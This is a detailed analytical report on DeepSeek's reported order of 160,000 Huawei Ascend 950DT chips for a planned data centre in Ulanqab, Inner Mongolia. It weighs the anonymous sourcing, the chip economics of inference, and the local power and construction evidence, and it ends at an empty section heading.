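# DeepSeek's plan for 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia

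## The companies, the chips and the restrictions behind the plan

DeepSeek, a Chinese artificial intelligence company, reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips in a data centre it is building in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. Bloomberg published the figure in September 2026, citing people familiar with the matter. According to TechNode, a news site covering Chinese technology, DeepSeek wants the chips to run its models and does not currently plan to train new ones on them. DeepSeek has confirmed neither the order nor the site, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*.

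### DeepSeek and Huawei

DeepSeek develops large language models, programs that produce text piece by piece, and became widely known with its R1 model in January 2025. It publishes its models' weights, the billions of numbers (also called parameters) that a model acquires in training and that determine its output. Anyone can download such an "open-weight" model and run it on their own machines. DeepSeek also runs the models itself and charges for access through an API, which lets other companies' software send text to a model and receive an answer.

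In April 2026, DeepSeek released previews of two V4 models, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash with 284 billion (DeepSeek, 2026). Both are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters to process each token (a word or part of one). V4-Pro uses 49 billion and V4-Flash uses 13 billion. Franzen (2026) reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* that a newer model, V4.1-Flash, followed in September with 552 billion parameters and a licence that permits commercial use.

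According to the Chinese trade outlet CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026), DeepSeek has said that a shortage of high-end computing power limits how much V4-Pro traffic it can serve, and that it expects to cut the price substantially once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems arrive in volume. The company does have money to spend, as its first outside funding round, in June 2026, raised more than $7 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *DeepSeek Plans 1-Gigawatt AI Data Center in Inner Mongolia*.

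Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, also designs the Ascend line of AI chips. Like most chip designers, it relies on a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to customers' designs. The leading foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, and the leading makers of memory for AI chips include Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. US restrictions have cut Huawei off from normal trade with all three. According to a teardown cited by the research group Epoch AI, Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, still contained TSMC silicon and Korean memory. Epoch AI writes that Huawei stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both in 2024 and 2025.

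Huawei depends much more on SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, for the 950 generation. US export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so SMIC cannot make transistors as small as TSMC's. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best mass-production process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, against 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* also described SMIC's yields, the share of chips that work, as poor in 2025.

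In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a talk at a company conference, Huawei executive Eric Xu (2025) acknowledged that mainland China would lag in manufacturing processes "for a relatively long time". To compensate for the slower speed of each chip, Huawei joins hundreds or thousands of Ascend chips with a fast internal network so that they work as one machine, which it calls a SuperPoD.

### Accelerators and their memory

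An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. It has thousands of small arithmetic units that carry out the same operation on many numbers at once, while an ordinary processor works through varied instructions a few at a time. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the most common accelerators.

The package that people call a chip holds at least a logic die, which does the arithmetic, and memory, which stores the model's weights and delivers them to the logic die. In the most capable accelerators this is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies connected to the neighboring logic die by thousands of densely packed wires. This short, wide connection makes HBM fast. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that one HBM4 stack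 delivers 1,638 gigabytes per second, while a standard server memory module delivers 51, though it holds somewhat more data.

HBM is hard to make because each added layer increases the risk of ruining the stack. Ma and Patterson found that its price per gigabyte rose by about a third between 2023 and 2025. It is also scarce worldwide. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency forecast that a shortage that began in 2025 will last at least until the end of 2027.

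### Training and inference

Training sets a model's parameters. The chips run text through the model, compare its predictions with the actual text, and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the error, repeating this for weeks. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text. Meta's Llama 3 8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so Patel and Singh estimate that its training took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. A single chip performing 10¹⁵ operations per second would need almost 23 years for that. Developers therefore split training over thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results, so the network between the chips matters as much as the chips.

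Inference means running the finished model to answer users. The parameters no longer change, and each token takes only about two operations per parameter. But users expect a reply within seconds, and the work continues as long as the service has customers.

Inference has two stages. In prefill, the chip processes all the tokens of the user's prompt at once. It stores intermediate results for each token in the key-value cache so it doesn't have to recompute them later. In decode, the chip produces the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. For every token, it must fetch the model's weights and the cache from memory again.

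Memory speed usually limits decode, while arithmetic usually limits prefill. For example, the weights of Llama 3 8B take up 8 gigabytes in FP8, a format that uses one byte for each number. At two operations per parameter, each token requires 16 billion operations. Huawei rates the Ascend 950DT at 10¹⁵ FP8 operations per second and its memory at 4 terabytes per second.

When the chip serves one user, it must read all 8 gigabytes to produce each token. This takes 2 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes 0.016 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and the user gets at most 500 tokens per second. Doubling the chip's memory speed would nearly double the output, but faster arithmetic would barely change it.

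If the user submits a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the chip again reads the weights in 2 milliseconds, but it uses them for all 1,000 tokens together. The arithmetic comes to 16 trillion operations and takes 16 milliseconds, eight times as long as reading the weights.

| Task | Data to read | Reading time | Arithmetic time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill of a 1,000-token prompt | 8 GB | 2 ms | 16 ms |
| Decode of one token for one user | 8 GB | 2 ms | 0.016 ms |
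| Decode of one token for each of 125 users | 75 GB | 19 ms | 2 ms |

The times are based on the chip's rated speeds, which real software does not reach, and leave out the smaller amount of arithmetic needed to compare tokens with one another.

The last row of the table shows the effect of the standard remedy, which is to serve many users in one batch. The chip then reads the weights once and produces a token for each user. With 125 users, reading the weights and doing the arithmetic would each take 2 milliseconds if the chip had only the weights to read. But it also has to read a separate cache for each user. For a conversation of about 4,000 tokens, Patel and Singh calculate a cache of 537 megabytes for this model at 16-bit precision, so 125 users add 67 gigabytes. Batching raises total output from 500 tokens per second to more than 6,000, but memory is still the bottleneck. Long conversations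 make this worse, because a single user's cache reaches 17 gigabytes at 128,000 tokens, twice the size of the weights.

Patel and Singh express the general rule as the ratio of a chip's arithmetic speed to its memory speed, which is the number of operations the chip must perform on each byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. For the 950DT, the ratio is 250. Decode for one user performs two operations per byte, and prefill of the 1,000-token prompt performs 2,000. *FengHuang* (2025) also reports a gap between decode and prefill in measurements on larger models. In Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, decode moves roughly 100 times as much data per operation as prefill.

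There are exceptions. *SPAD* (2025), a proposal for separate prefill and decode chips, modelled an Nvidia H100 and found that very short prompts, such as those of 64 tokens, make prefill more sensitive to memory speed because the chip does too little arithmetic with each weight it reads. Very long prompts have a similar effect. Large batches can push decode towards the chip's arithmetic limit.

DeepSeek's prices roughly follow this division between prefill and decode. Franzen reported that, outside peak hours, V4.1-Flash costs $0.15 per million tokens of new input and $0.60 per million tokens of output. Input that DeepSeek has already processed and cached costs $0.003 per million. Prices don't only reflect costs, and competition may explain part of the gap, but the pattern is what one would expect if decode is the more expensive stage and a stored cache saves most of the work of prefill.

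Prefill and decode strain different parts of a chip, so large data centres commonly run them on separate machines, as *HyPAIC* (2026) notes. Huawei has made two versions of its 2026 accelerator around the same logic die, one for each stage. The Ascend 950PR, meant for prefill, has cheaper, slower memory than the Ascend 950DT, which is meant for decode and training (hence "DT"). DeepSeek's reported order is for the 950DT.

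### Clusters and gigawatts

A cluster is a large number of accelerators in one place, joined by a network so that they can share work. Some sharing is unavoidable because V4-Pro is too large for one chip. Its download is 865 gigabytes, according to *DeepSeek V4* by the software developer Willison (2026), and one 950DT has 144 gigabytes of memory. Six chips fall just short of holding the weights, while seven can hold them with about 143 gigabytes left for users' caches. The mixture-of-experts design does not reduce the memory needed. Only 49 billion parameters are used for a given token, but the next token may need different ones, so all of them have to stay in memory.

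A cluster that serves users can be divided into many groups of chips, each running its own copy of the model and answering its own share of requests, but training one large model requires far more of the chips to work in step. If the network or software connecting them is weak, the 160,000 chips could therefore be adequate for serving users but not for training.

Companies often describe data centres by how much power they can draw, in gigawatts (billions of watts), instead of by their chips. Two sites with the same power can have different computing capacity, because some chips perform more operations per watt. A site that drew one gigawatt all year would use about 8.8 terawatt-hours, close to 2% of the 485 terawatt-hours that the International Energy Agency estimates for all the world's data centres in 2025.

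It also matters whether the figure covers the whole site or only the computers, because cooling and power conversion use electricity too. According to The Energy Mag, Chinese planners want data centres in Inner Mongolia to draw less than 1.2 watts in total for each watt used by computing equipment. At a ratio of 1.2, a site drawing one gigawatt in total would have about 830 megawatts for its computers.

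Huawei already operates a data centre at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, with 170 megawatts of computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that its computing power equals that of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a model that first shipped in 2022. DeepSeek's site would draw roughly six times as much power as Horinger, but less than the two gigawatts planned for a campus that the energy company Envision opened in the same city, Ulanqab, in August 2026, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). The 160,000 Huawei chips are only part of what DeepSeek reportedly intends to install.

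### Restrictions from Washington and encouragement from Beijing

DeepSeek built its reputation on Nvidia hardware, training its V3 model, the predecessor of R1, on 2,048 H800 chips. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China. The ban covers Nvidia's Blackwell generation, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), which reports allegations that DeepSeek obtained some of them anyway. The Chinese government encourages AI companies to buy domestic processors, and the delivery company Meituan said in June 2026 that it had trained a model on 50,000 Chinese chips, according to Outlook Business. A Chinese developer that wants well over 100,000 accelerators in one place therefore has few legal suppliers, and Huawei is the largest Chinese one.

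## What unnamed sources have said

Almost everything known about the plan comes from two Bloomberg stories, published on 30 July and 4 September 2026, that rely on anonymous sources. Other outlets repeated the stories in several languages, sometimes with significant changes.

### The July report

Bloomberg's first story described the site. According to *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026), by 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of the Chinese news portal Phoenix, DeepSeek intended to add one gigawatt of computing capacity in Ulanqab, about 350 kilometres north-west of Beijing. Two people said the company was pushing to have at least part of it running by the end of 2027 or early 2028. Which chips DeepSeek would use was still unknown.

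DeepSeek planned to build its own facility and to lease capacity from other companies. It is unclear whether the gigawatt includes the leased capacity, though The Energy Mag and others simply wrote of a one-gigawatt data centre. The Energy Mag also gave the expected opening as "by the end of 2027", omitting the possibility of early 2028.

The location had been partly known since April, when CnTechPost's *DeepSeek plans Inner Mongolia data center ahead of new AI model launch* (2026) reported that DeepSeek was advertising jobs in Ulanqab. The project's size was more newsworthy, because at one gigawatt it would far exceed any facility that a Chinese company then had in operation. US companies were working on sites of three and five gigawatts. Zhipu, another Chinese AI developer, was also building a one-gigawatt project and planned to use only Chinese chips.

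### The September report

Five weeks later, Bloomberg reported the supplier, the chip and the number. AInauten's *DeepSeek Plans Big Huawei AI Chip Order to Power New Data Center*, an item on a news aggregator, reproduces the story's opening sentence, which gives the number as "at least 160,000". Сизов (2026) translated most of the story into Ukrainian in *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei*. The translation shows which claims came from several people and which came from only one.

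| Claim | Report | Source given by Bloomberg |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek will add one gigawatt of capacity at Ulanqab | July | People familiar with the matter |
| At least part of it should run by late 2027 or early 2028 | July | Two people |
| DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips | September | People familiar with the matter |
| The schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make | September | People familiar with the matter |
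| DeepSeek does not currently plan to train models on these chips | September | One person |
| Memory shortages limit Huawei's 950DT output in 2026 | September | One person |
| Filling the order could take more than a year | September | People familiar with the matter |
| China may have several clusters of this size by the time the site opens | September | One person with knowledge of Huawei's production capacity |

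The claim about training deserves some caution because it has a single source and Huawei designed and marketed the 950DT partly for training. The word "currently" also means that DeepSeek's plans could change. However, there are technical reasons to prefer these chips for inference, and Bloomberg added that DeepSeek had tried to train earlier models on Huawei hardware but still relied on Nvidia for training.

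Bloomberg's sources also said DeepSeek wants more of Huawei's best chips than Huawei can make. According to Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026), Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek had asked Chinese officials to encourage Huawei to deliver faster. If so, DeepSeek regards Huawei's output as the main obstacle and does not expect ordinary commercial bargaining to overcome it.

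The 160,000 chips would not fill the site. *DeepSeek plans massive Huawei chip order for Mongolia data center* (The News International, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's story, says it is unclear which chips would fill the rest. It also says Trump administration officials have asserted that DeepSeek has installed Nvidia Blackwell chips in Inner Mongolia, a claim Bloomberg had not verified.

Bloomberg called the planned installation potentially one of the largest known clusters of Huawei AI chips, and later in the article wrote that it would surpass the other publicly known ones. For comparison, Channel Insider cites a 10,000-chip Ascend cluster in Shenzhen and Meituan's 50,000 domestic chips. Huawei's own site at Horinger is closer in size. Epoch AI believes that it uses Ascend 910B and 910C chips, which are slower than an H100, so it probably takes well over 81,000 of them to match 81,000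 H100s. Epoch AI also projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2028, about when DeepSeek's site would open. "One of the largest" is therefore a safer description than "the largest", the wording in the headline *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 快科技.

### How the story changed as others repeated it

The outlets that repeated the September report do not appear to have had their own sources. TechNode attributes the plan to people familiar with the matter but credits Bloomberg at the end. 快科技 refers only to "reports" and insiders, but its details closely match Bloomberg's. AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026) gives the Taiwanese site TechNews as its source. The number of articles containing the figure of 160,000 therefore does not show how well supported it is.

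Some versions changed "at least 160,000" chips. AsiaAI.FYI gives 160,000 as the size of the order, and a subheading in The News International has "more than 160,000". A larger difference concerns Huawei's total output of the 950DT in 2026, which Channel Insider and Outlook Business both give as the "low hundreds of thousands", while Сизов and 快科技 give it as "hundreds of thousands". DeepSeek's minimum would be 80% of Huawei's output if Huawei makes 200,000 of the chips in a year, but only 20% if it makes 800,000, which would make the plan look much easier to fulfil.

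Other versions of the story made the plan sound more certain than Bloomberg had. AsiaAI.FYI wrote of DeepSeek's "decision to commit" to the chips and valued the order at $2.56 billion, which equals 160,000 chips at the $16,000 price in the site's chart. The other accounts of Bloomberg's story give no value, and The Next Web described the value as undisclosed, so the figure is best treated as an outside estimate.

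Bloomberg's sources indicated that Huawei could not yet supply the chips and that DeepSeek did not intend to train on them. AInauten's commentary nevertheless took the plan as evidence that Chinese chips are already available on a scale that supports "serious training runs". The News International wrongly attributed the lack of production capacity to DeepSeek, which does not manufacture the chips.

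The Next Web differs most from the rest. It credits Bloomberg but states that neither the size of the order nor the chip model has been disclosed. It may have meant that the companies had not disclosed them, or it may have worked from an incomplete version of the story. AInauten carries a headline that mentions a "big" order but gives neither detail. Either way, The Next Web's wording is not evidence against the figure of 160,000, because it offers no competing figure and cites no source who disputes it.

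Bloomberg's sources said that filling the order could take more than a year. This refers to how long delivery would last, not to a delay, and the reports give no original delivery date from which to measure one. If deliveries began soon after the September report and took somewhat more than a year, they would end in late 2027 or later. The first part of the site is due to open at roughly that time, so a long delivery need not hold up the opening.

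### Whether DeepSeek has signed a contract

The reports do not make clear whether DeepSeek has already placed the order. Bloomberg's headline describes an order DeepSeek is planning, while the text refers to the time needed to fill "DeepSeek's order" as though one already existed. The sources asked for anonymity because they were discussing a confidential deal, but "deal" can mean either a signed contract or one under negotiation. The reports mention no signature, price or delivery dates, and The Next Web lists the existence of a signed contract among the undisclosed details. The wording suggests that DeepSeek and Huawei had at least discussed a purchase of this size.

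DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment in July or September, and a Huawei spokesperson had no immediate comment in September. Companies often decline to discuss purchases, so the lack of comment is weak evidence either way.

According to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, a leaked transcript of an investor meeting has Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, saying that the company had an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei accelerators. This is compatible with Bloomberg's larger figure, which is a plan for late 2027 rather than an existing allocation. Together, the figures suggest that DeepSeek would need about ten times as many Huawei chips as it had secured at the time.

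### The record of earlier anonymous reports

Bloomberg's story is good evidence that people with access to the plan described it this way in early September 2026, but it cannot show that DeepSeek will carry the plan out. Readers cannot tell whether the sources worked for DeepSeek, Huawei, an investor or the government, or whether several of them got the number from the same document.

Some of the unnamed sources may have had reasons to disclose the plan. DeepSeek was in talks to raise billions of dollars for infrastructure, and a large chip plan could appeal to investors. Someone who wanted faster deliveries might have hoped that publicity would pressure Huawei. There is no evidence that either motive played a part, but both would be reasons to give a high number.

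Earlier stories about DeepSeek provide a rough check on how such reports turn out. The Information, a US technology news site, has published many of them:

- In August 2025, three people told the site that DeepSeek had decided to train some of its models on Huawei chips. The outcome is mixed. Bloomberg's September report has DeepSeek still relying on Nvidia for training, while Tech Buzz China cites a Reuters report that Ascend chips did some of the training of V4. Both can be true, because training has several stages and the first, pre-training, needs by far the most computing power.
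- On 9 January 2026, two people with direct knowledge expected DeepSeek to launch V4 "in the coming weeks". The preview came out on 24 April, fifteen weeks later.
- On 3 April 2026, the site reported that V4 was a few weeks away and would run on Huawei's latest chips. Both predictions were right. Chow and Chen, in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*, reported that Huawei announced support for V4 on the 950PR and 950DT within hours of the release.
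- On 17 April 2026, five people said that DeepSeek was raising outside money for the first time, at a valuation of more than $10 billion. Five days later the reported valuation was more than $20 billion. The funding round did take place, in June.

In these cases the sources were mostly right about what DeepSeek was doing, but less reliable about dates and amounts. If the same is true here, DeepSeek's intention to buy Huawei chips in very large numbers is more believable than the exact figure of 160,000 or an opening in late 2027. But these are only a few cases, reported by a different newsroom that probably had different sources.

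TrendForce's *Huawei Brings Forward Ascend 950DT Deployment to August* (2026), published in June, also linked DeepSeek to this chip, citing the Chinese site Mydrivers as expecting DeepSeek to be among the first companies to deploy it. According to the same report, DeepSeek would release V4.1 in June and perhaps V4.2 in August, but V4.1-Flash did not appear until September. The report supports the choice of chip but doesn't mention Ulanqab or an order of this size.

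### Reports since September

On 21 September, The Information published claims that do not fit easily with Bloomberg's. *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls* reported that Liang told investors that training more of DeepSeek's models on Chinese chips was a major priority. Two people said that Liang expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026.

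These may well be 950DTs, because Huawei built that version for training and TrendForce gives its original launch date as the fourth quarter. If so, DeepSeek would be training on the same type of chip that Bloomberg's source associated only with inference. The simplest way to reconcile the two reports is that DeepSeek wants a smaller number of 950DTs for training elsewhere and the 160,000 at Ulanqab for serving users. Alternatively, Bloomberg's single source may have been wrong, or Liang may have been describing an ambition to investors before the company had a firm plan.

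The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips* cites two people as saying that DeepSeek is working closely with Huawei on the design of future chips. This makes a large purchase more plausible, since a company that helps design hardware has more reason to commit to it, but it does not confirm the number of chips or their destination.

The chip model could still change. Reuters' *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips* (2026) reported on 17 September that Huawei plans to launch its next-generation chip, the 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027. The first part of the Ulanqab site is due to open months later. If 950DT deliveries run into 2028, DeepSeek may prefer to take some of the newer chips. It could then install fewer than 160,000 950DTs without cutting back the project.

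## Public traces of the site at Ulanqab

DeepSeek's job advertisements are the best public evidence for the site. They show that the company is hiring people to build and run data centres in Ulanqab and has gigawatt-scale campuses in mind. No land, power or construction record in DeepSeek's name has been found to corroborate them.

### DeepSeek's job advertisements

In April 2026, DeepSeek's recruitment page listed Ulanqab as a place of work for the first time, along with Hangzhou and Beijing. According to *当乌兰察布遇见DeepSeek* (2026), published by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, the company wanted a senior delivery manager and a senior operations engineer for its data centres. CnTechPost reported that the work covered projects from their start through construction to daily operation, and paid up to 30,000 yuan ($4,400) a month. The listings did not prove that DeepSeek would build anything itself,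 because a company that rents space also needs people to fit out the rooms and look after the servers.

A job advert for a data-centre design planner followed on 9 June. DeepSeek told recruits they would help plan and build infrastructure "from MW to GW" scale, and that their decisions could affect tens of thousands of GPUs and hundreds of thousands of servers, as quoted in 量子位's *DeepSeek开招土木老哥*. These figures can't be used to estimate the cluster's size because they include more servers than GPUs, while one AI server normally holds several accelerators. The job was also in Hangzhou, where DeepSeek has its headquarters, according to 东方财富网's *新信号！DeepSeek招人 将建设GW级数据中心？* (2026).

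By August, DeepSeek was recruiting a whole data-centre team for Beijing, Hangzhou and Ulanqab, including electrical, heating and civil engineers, TechNode reported in *DeepSeek Expands Hiring for AI Data-Center Infrastructure* (2026). The job descriptions ranged from megawatt-scale rooms to gigawatt-scale campuses, according to TechNode. "Every generation encounters its own infrastructure revolution," DeepSeek wrote, as translated by Ma in *DeepSeek, Other Chinese Tech Firms Show Signs of Expanding Into AI Infrastructure*. The next line, which 孙 (2026) quotes in Chinese in *DeepSeek，为何要招土木人才？*, compares AI computing clusters to railways, power grids and the internet.

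Bloomberg had already cited a similar advertisement in July. According to 凤凰网科技, it was for jobs helping to build a gigawatt-scale campus, but the jobs could be in any of the three cities. No passage quoted in the press places the campus in Ulanqab, though that is still the natural reading because it is the only one of the three with cheap land and power. However, recruitment advertisements tend to be ambitious, and this one gave no opening date.

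### Local records and satellite images

虎嗅网 reports that an article on the Ulanqab municipal government's website described DeepSeek's arrival as "not an isolated case", and that the city's big-data bureau listed DeepSeek with Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu as companies with model-training projects there. The government website cited DeepSeek's job advertisement, so it is not fully independent evidence, and the bureau's list may refer to work that DeepSeek does in rented rooms rather than at a site of its own.

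The state-owned newspaper China Daily published a more cautious account, *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026), on 8 August. In it, several sources confirmed that DeepSeek was discussing cooperation with the local authorities, but added that the two sides had not committed to a data centre. DeepSeek was instead leasing a limited amount of equipment from local providers. Like Bloomberg's sources, these are anonymous, and the talks may have advanced in the four weeks before the September report. Their account is still a reason to doubt that the site was settled when Bloomberg first described it.

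虎嗅网 reports that Alibaba amended the official filing for a 2.45 billion yuan extension in April 2026 and that ByteDance set up a local subsidiary with 400 million yuan of registered capital, but it gives no comparable record for DeepSeek. Bloomberg's July story mentioned a third-party list of local approvals covering more than a dozen companies, but 凤凰网科技 does not say whether DeepSeek was on it.

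The lack of records is only weak evidence against the project. DeepSeek could use a subsidiary whose name does not mention it, as ByteDance does. If DeepSeek leases part of the capacity, the landlord would file the papers. Some official record should still exist before construction starts, because large projects now need national approval first, according to the energy research firm BloombergNEF, cited in The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026).

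Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centres, partly from satellite images, and its overview of them mentions no DeepSeek site. *DeepSeek Ulanqab*, an entry in the online directory Data Center Map, lists the project as planned and its exact location as not public. Without a location, nobody can tell which of the city's many building sites to examine in satellite images.

Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) uses images to follow another campus in Ulanqab, run by the Chinese data-centre operator VNET, from land clearing in March 2024 onwards. It estimates from the finished buildings and their cooling equipment that the campus has 221 megawatts of computing equipment in operation and will reach 700 megawatts in the third quarter of 2027. It names ByteDance as the user but marks this as speculative, and its identification of the chips as Huawei's Ascend 910C is also an estimate. Images of DeepSeek's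 site could therefore help to establish its size and opening date, but probably not which chips it uses.

If Epoch AI is right about the chips, VNET's campus already has the computing power of 123,000 H100s, more than Huawei's site at Horinger.

The VNET images also help to judge DeepSeek's schedule. The campus's eastern buildings took roughly a year each from land clearing to operation, and the western ones are on course to take about two. Even at the faster pace, a site opening at the end of 2027 would need cleared land by the end of 2026. But Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026) reports that a builder can deliver a prefabricated AI data centre in Ulanqab in 100 days, so an empty plot in late 2026 would not rule out the reported opening date.

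### Why companies build in Ulanqab

Ulanqab's main attraction is cheap electricity. Xinhua's *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (2026) puts the price at as little as 0.35 yuan (about 5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour. An employee of the cloud company UCloud quotes 0.32 yuan in Zhang's *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes, Ulanqab is emerging* (2026). Prices in eastern China are generally above 0.6 yuan, according to 虎嗅网. A one-gigawatt site running at 80% of capacity uses about 7 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so a difference of 0.25 yuan per kilowatt-hour would save it about 1.75 billion yuan ($260 million) a year.

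Some data centres pay even less by connecting directly to a wind or solar farm, which avoids public grid fees. 虎嗅网 estimates that this saves another 0.07 yuan per kilowatt-hour, or close to 500 million yuan a year for a one-gigawatt site. Zhang reports that the operator Centrin Data already does this in Ulanqab, with 300 megawatts of wind and solar capacity and a dedicated 16-kilometre line.

虎嗅网 argues that grid ownership explains the boom better than the weather. A company owned by the Inner Mongolian government runs the grid in the west of the region, while the national State Grid runs the grid in the east. Direct connections take revenue from the grid operator, and in the west the same government that wants the data centres can decide to accept the loss. Of the 42 AI computing projects added in Inner Mongolia in the first half of 2026, 37 were in three western cities, including 20 in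 Ulanqab. The east has similar wind and cold, and the eastern city of Chifeng is slightly closer to Beijing.

The comparison is suggestive, but the western cities also had a head start, as Huawei signed up for a data centre in Ulanqab in 2013. Demand for AI computing more likely explains the timing of the boom than the grid's ownership, which did not change when the boom began. Caixin Global reported that demand at Alibaba's facilities in the city jumped in late 2023 and used up the available capacity.

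Ulanqab's climate reduces the electricity a site needs. The average temperature is 4.3°C, and operators can cool their servers with outside air for nearly ten months a year, according to *云起乌兰察布，乘势！* (2026), a promotional piece from the regional news service 内蒙古新闻网. According to the same piece, the best local sites use 1.1 watts in total for every watt of computing, below the planners' limit of 1.2. At 1.1, a one-gigawatt site would have about 910 megawatts for computing.

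Ulanqab is 240 kilometres from Beijing in a straight line; the 350 kilometres in Bloomberg's reports is presumably the distance by road. In 2017 Ulanqab began laying two direct fibre-optic cables to the capital, which give a round-trip delay of 4.2 milliseconds, according to Beijing Review's *How a remote steppe in Inner Mongolia became the beating heart* (2026). The train takes under two hours. 虎嗅网 considers the train more important than the cables for a company like DeepSeek, because training is not sensitive to such delays, but engineers must fix faults at a large new site in person.

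National policy also favours the city. Inner Mongolia is one of eight computing hubs that China has designated under its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme, which started in 2022. Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* reports that the western hubs take on more of the work that can wait, such as offline analysis and backup, while the east keeps the urgent tasks. Hub status brings investment and better network access, but The Star reports that new data centres in the region must get more than 80% of their electricity from renewable sources, directly or by buying certificates.

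The location is compatible with Bloomberg's claim that the chips are for inference, because a chatbot's user waits seconds for an answer and would not notice 4 milliseconds of delay. Under the division of labour described above, DeepSeek would be expected to train models in Ulanqab and serve users from somewhere closer to them, and an Alibaba Cloud manager quoted by Caixin Global sees the industry moving that way.

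### Announced capacity and operating capacity

Ulanqab has become one of the largest building sites for data centres in China. In October 2026, Liu Junping, an official of the city's high-tech zone, told Xinhua that 22 computing projects were under construction there, with nearly 30,000 workers. In August, companies signed 12 projects worth more than 130 billion yuan, according to 快科技's *北方小城化身中国最热AI工地！近3万建设工人 Deepseek梁文锋在此砸下400亿* (2026). Five of the companies disclosed their planned power, totalling 6.3 gigawatts, including two gigawatts from VNET and 1.3 from the warehouse and data-centre operator GLP. DeepSeek is not among the five, though any of them could lease it space.

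The investment bank Goldman Sachs, cited in 虎嗅网's *我的五线老家成了“Token之都”* (2026), counted 12.5 gigawatts of committed capacity in Ulanqab by June 2026, but only about 1.2 gigawatts in operation. Many of the projects were still going through paperwork.

| | Announced or planned | In operation |
|---|---|---|
| All data centres, power (June 2026) | 12.5 GW | About 1.2 GW |
| All data centres, server racks (October 2026) | More than 5 million | 460,000 |
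| VNET's Bayin campus, computing equipment | 700 MW by late 2027 | 221 MW |
| Envision's campus | 2 GW | Not disclosed |

The first two rows come from separate counts, and both give an operating share of just under a tenth. Ulanqab's data centres used 4 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in the first half of 2026, according to local statistics cited by Caixin Global. That is an average draw of about 0.9 gigawatts, which is plausible for 1.2 gigawatts of capacity in partial use. Xinhua expects them to use 9 billion kilowatt-hours over the whole year. DeepSeek's site would use about as much in a year if it ran at a full gigawatt.

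Envision announced on 6 August that its campus had entered operation, but Global Times notes that the two gigawatts are only the planned total. The company told China Daily that the main building has room for a million AI chips and at least a million petaflops of computing power (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second). According to Zhang, all the data centres in Ulanqab together had only 190,000 petaflops in October. 凤凰网's *内蒙这座被低估的草原小城，挤满了互联网大厂* (2026) cites the city's figure of 172,000 for the end of June. Envision's figure may be higher partly because it counts operations in a less precise number format, but the gap is so large that the building was probably still mostly empty.

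A shortage of power could hold back some announced projects. A city official told Xinhua that the land around the high-tech zone has room for another 10 gigawatts of wind and solar power, enough to cover future growth in demand. These could generate more than 30 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which would run about 3.4 gigawatts of data centres around the clock, far less than the 12.5 gigawatts that companies have committed to. The city would need other sources of power or, more likely, some projects will shrink or never open. BloombergNEF also sees a risk of overcapacity, according to The Star.

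DeepSeek's project is among the more believable ones, because the company needs the computing power for its own service and does not have to find tenants. The company is already recruiting in the city and could rent more space from nearby operators if its own building ran late. A large DeepSeek site in Ulanqab is therefore likely, even without a public approval or a known plot of land. The chips it will hold are still unconfirmed. DeepSeek's June advertisement mentioned only GPUs, which in the industry often means any accelerator, and no local record ties the site to Huawei.

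## Huawei's specifications for the Ascend 950DT

Huawei has published several sets of figures for the Ascend 950DT. In September 2025, Xu announced a chip with one petaflop of FP8 arithmetic, two petaflops in the 4-bit format FP4, and 144 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second. The systems on Huawei's product pages contain somewhat slower versions with 96 gigabytes of memory. Bloomberg's sources named the model but not the version, so it is unclear which version DeepSeek would receive.

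### Versions of the chip

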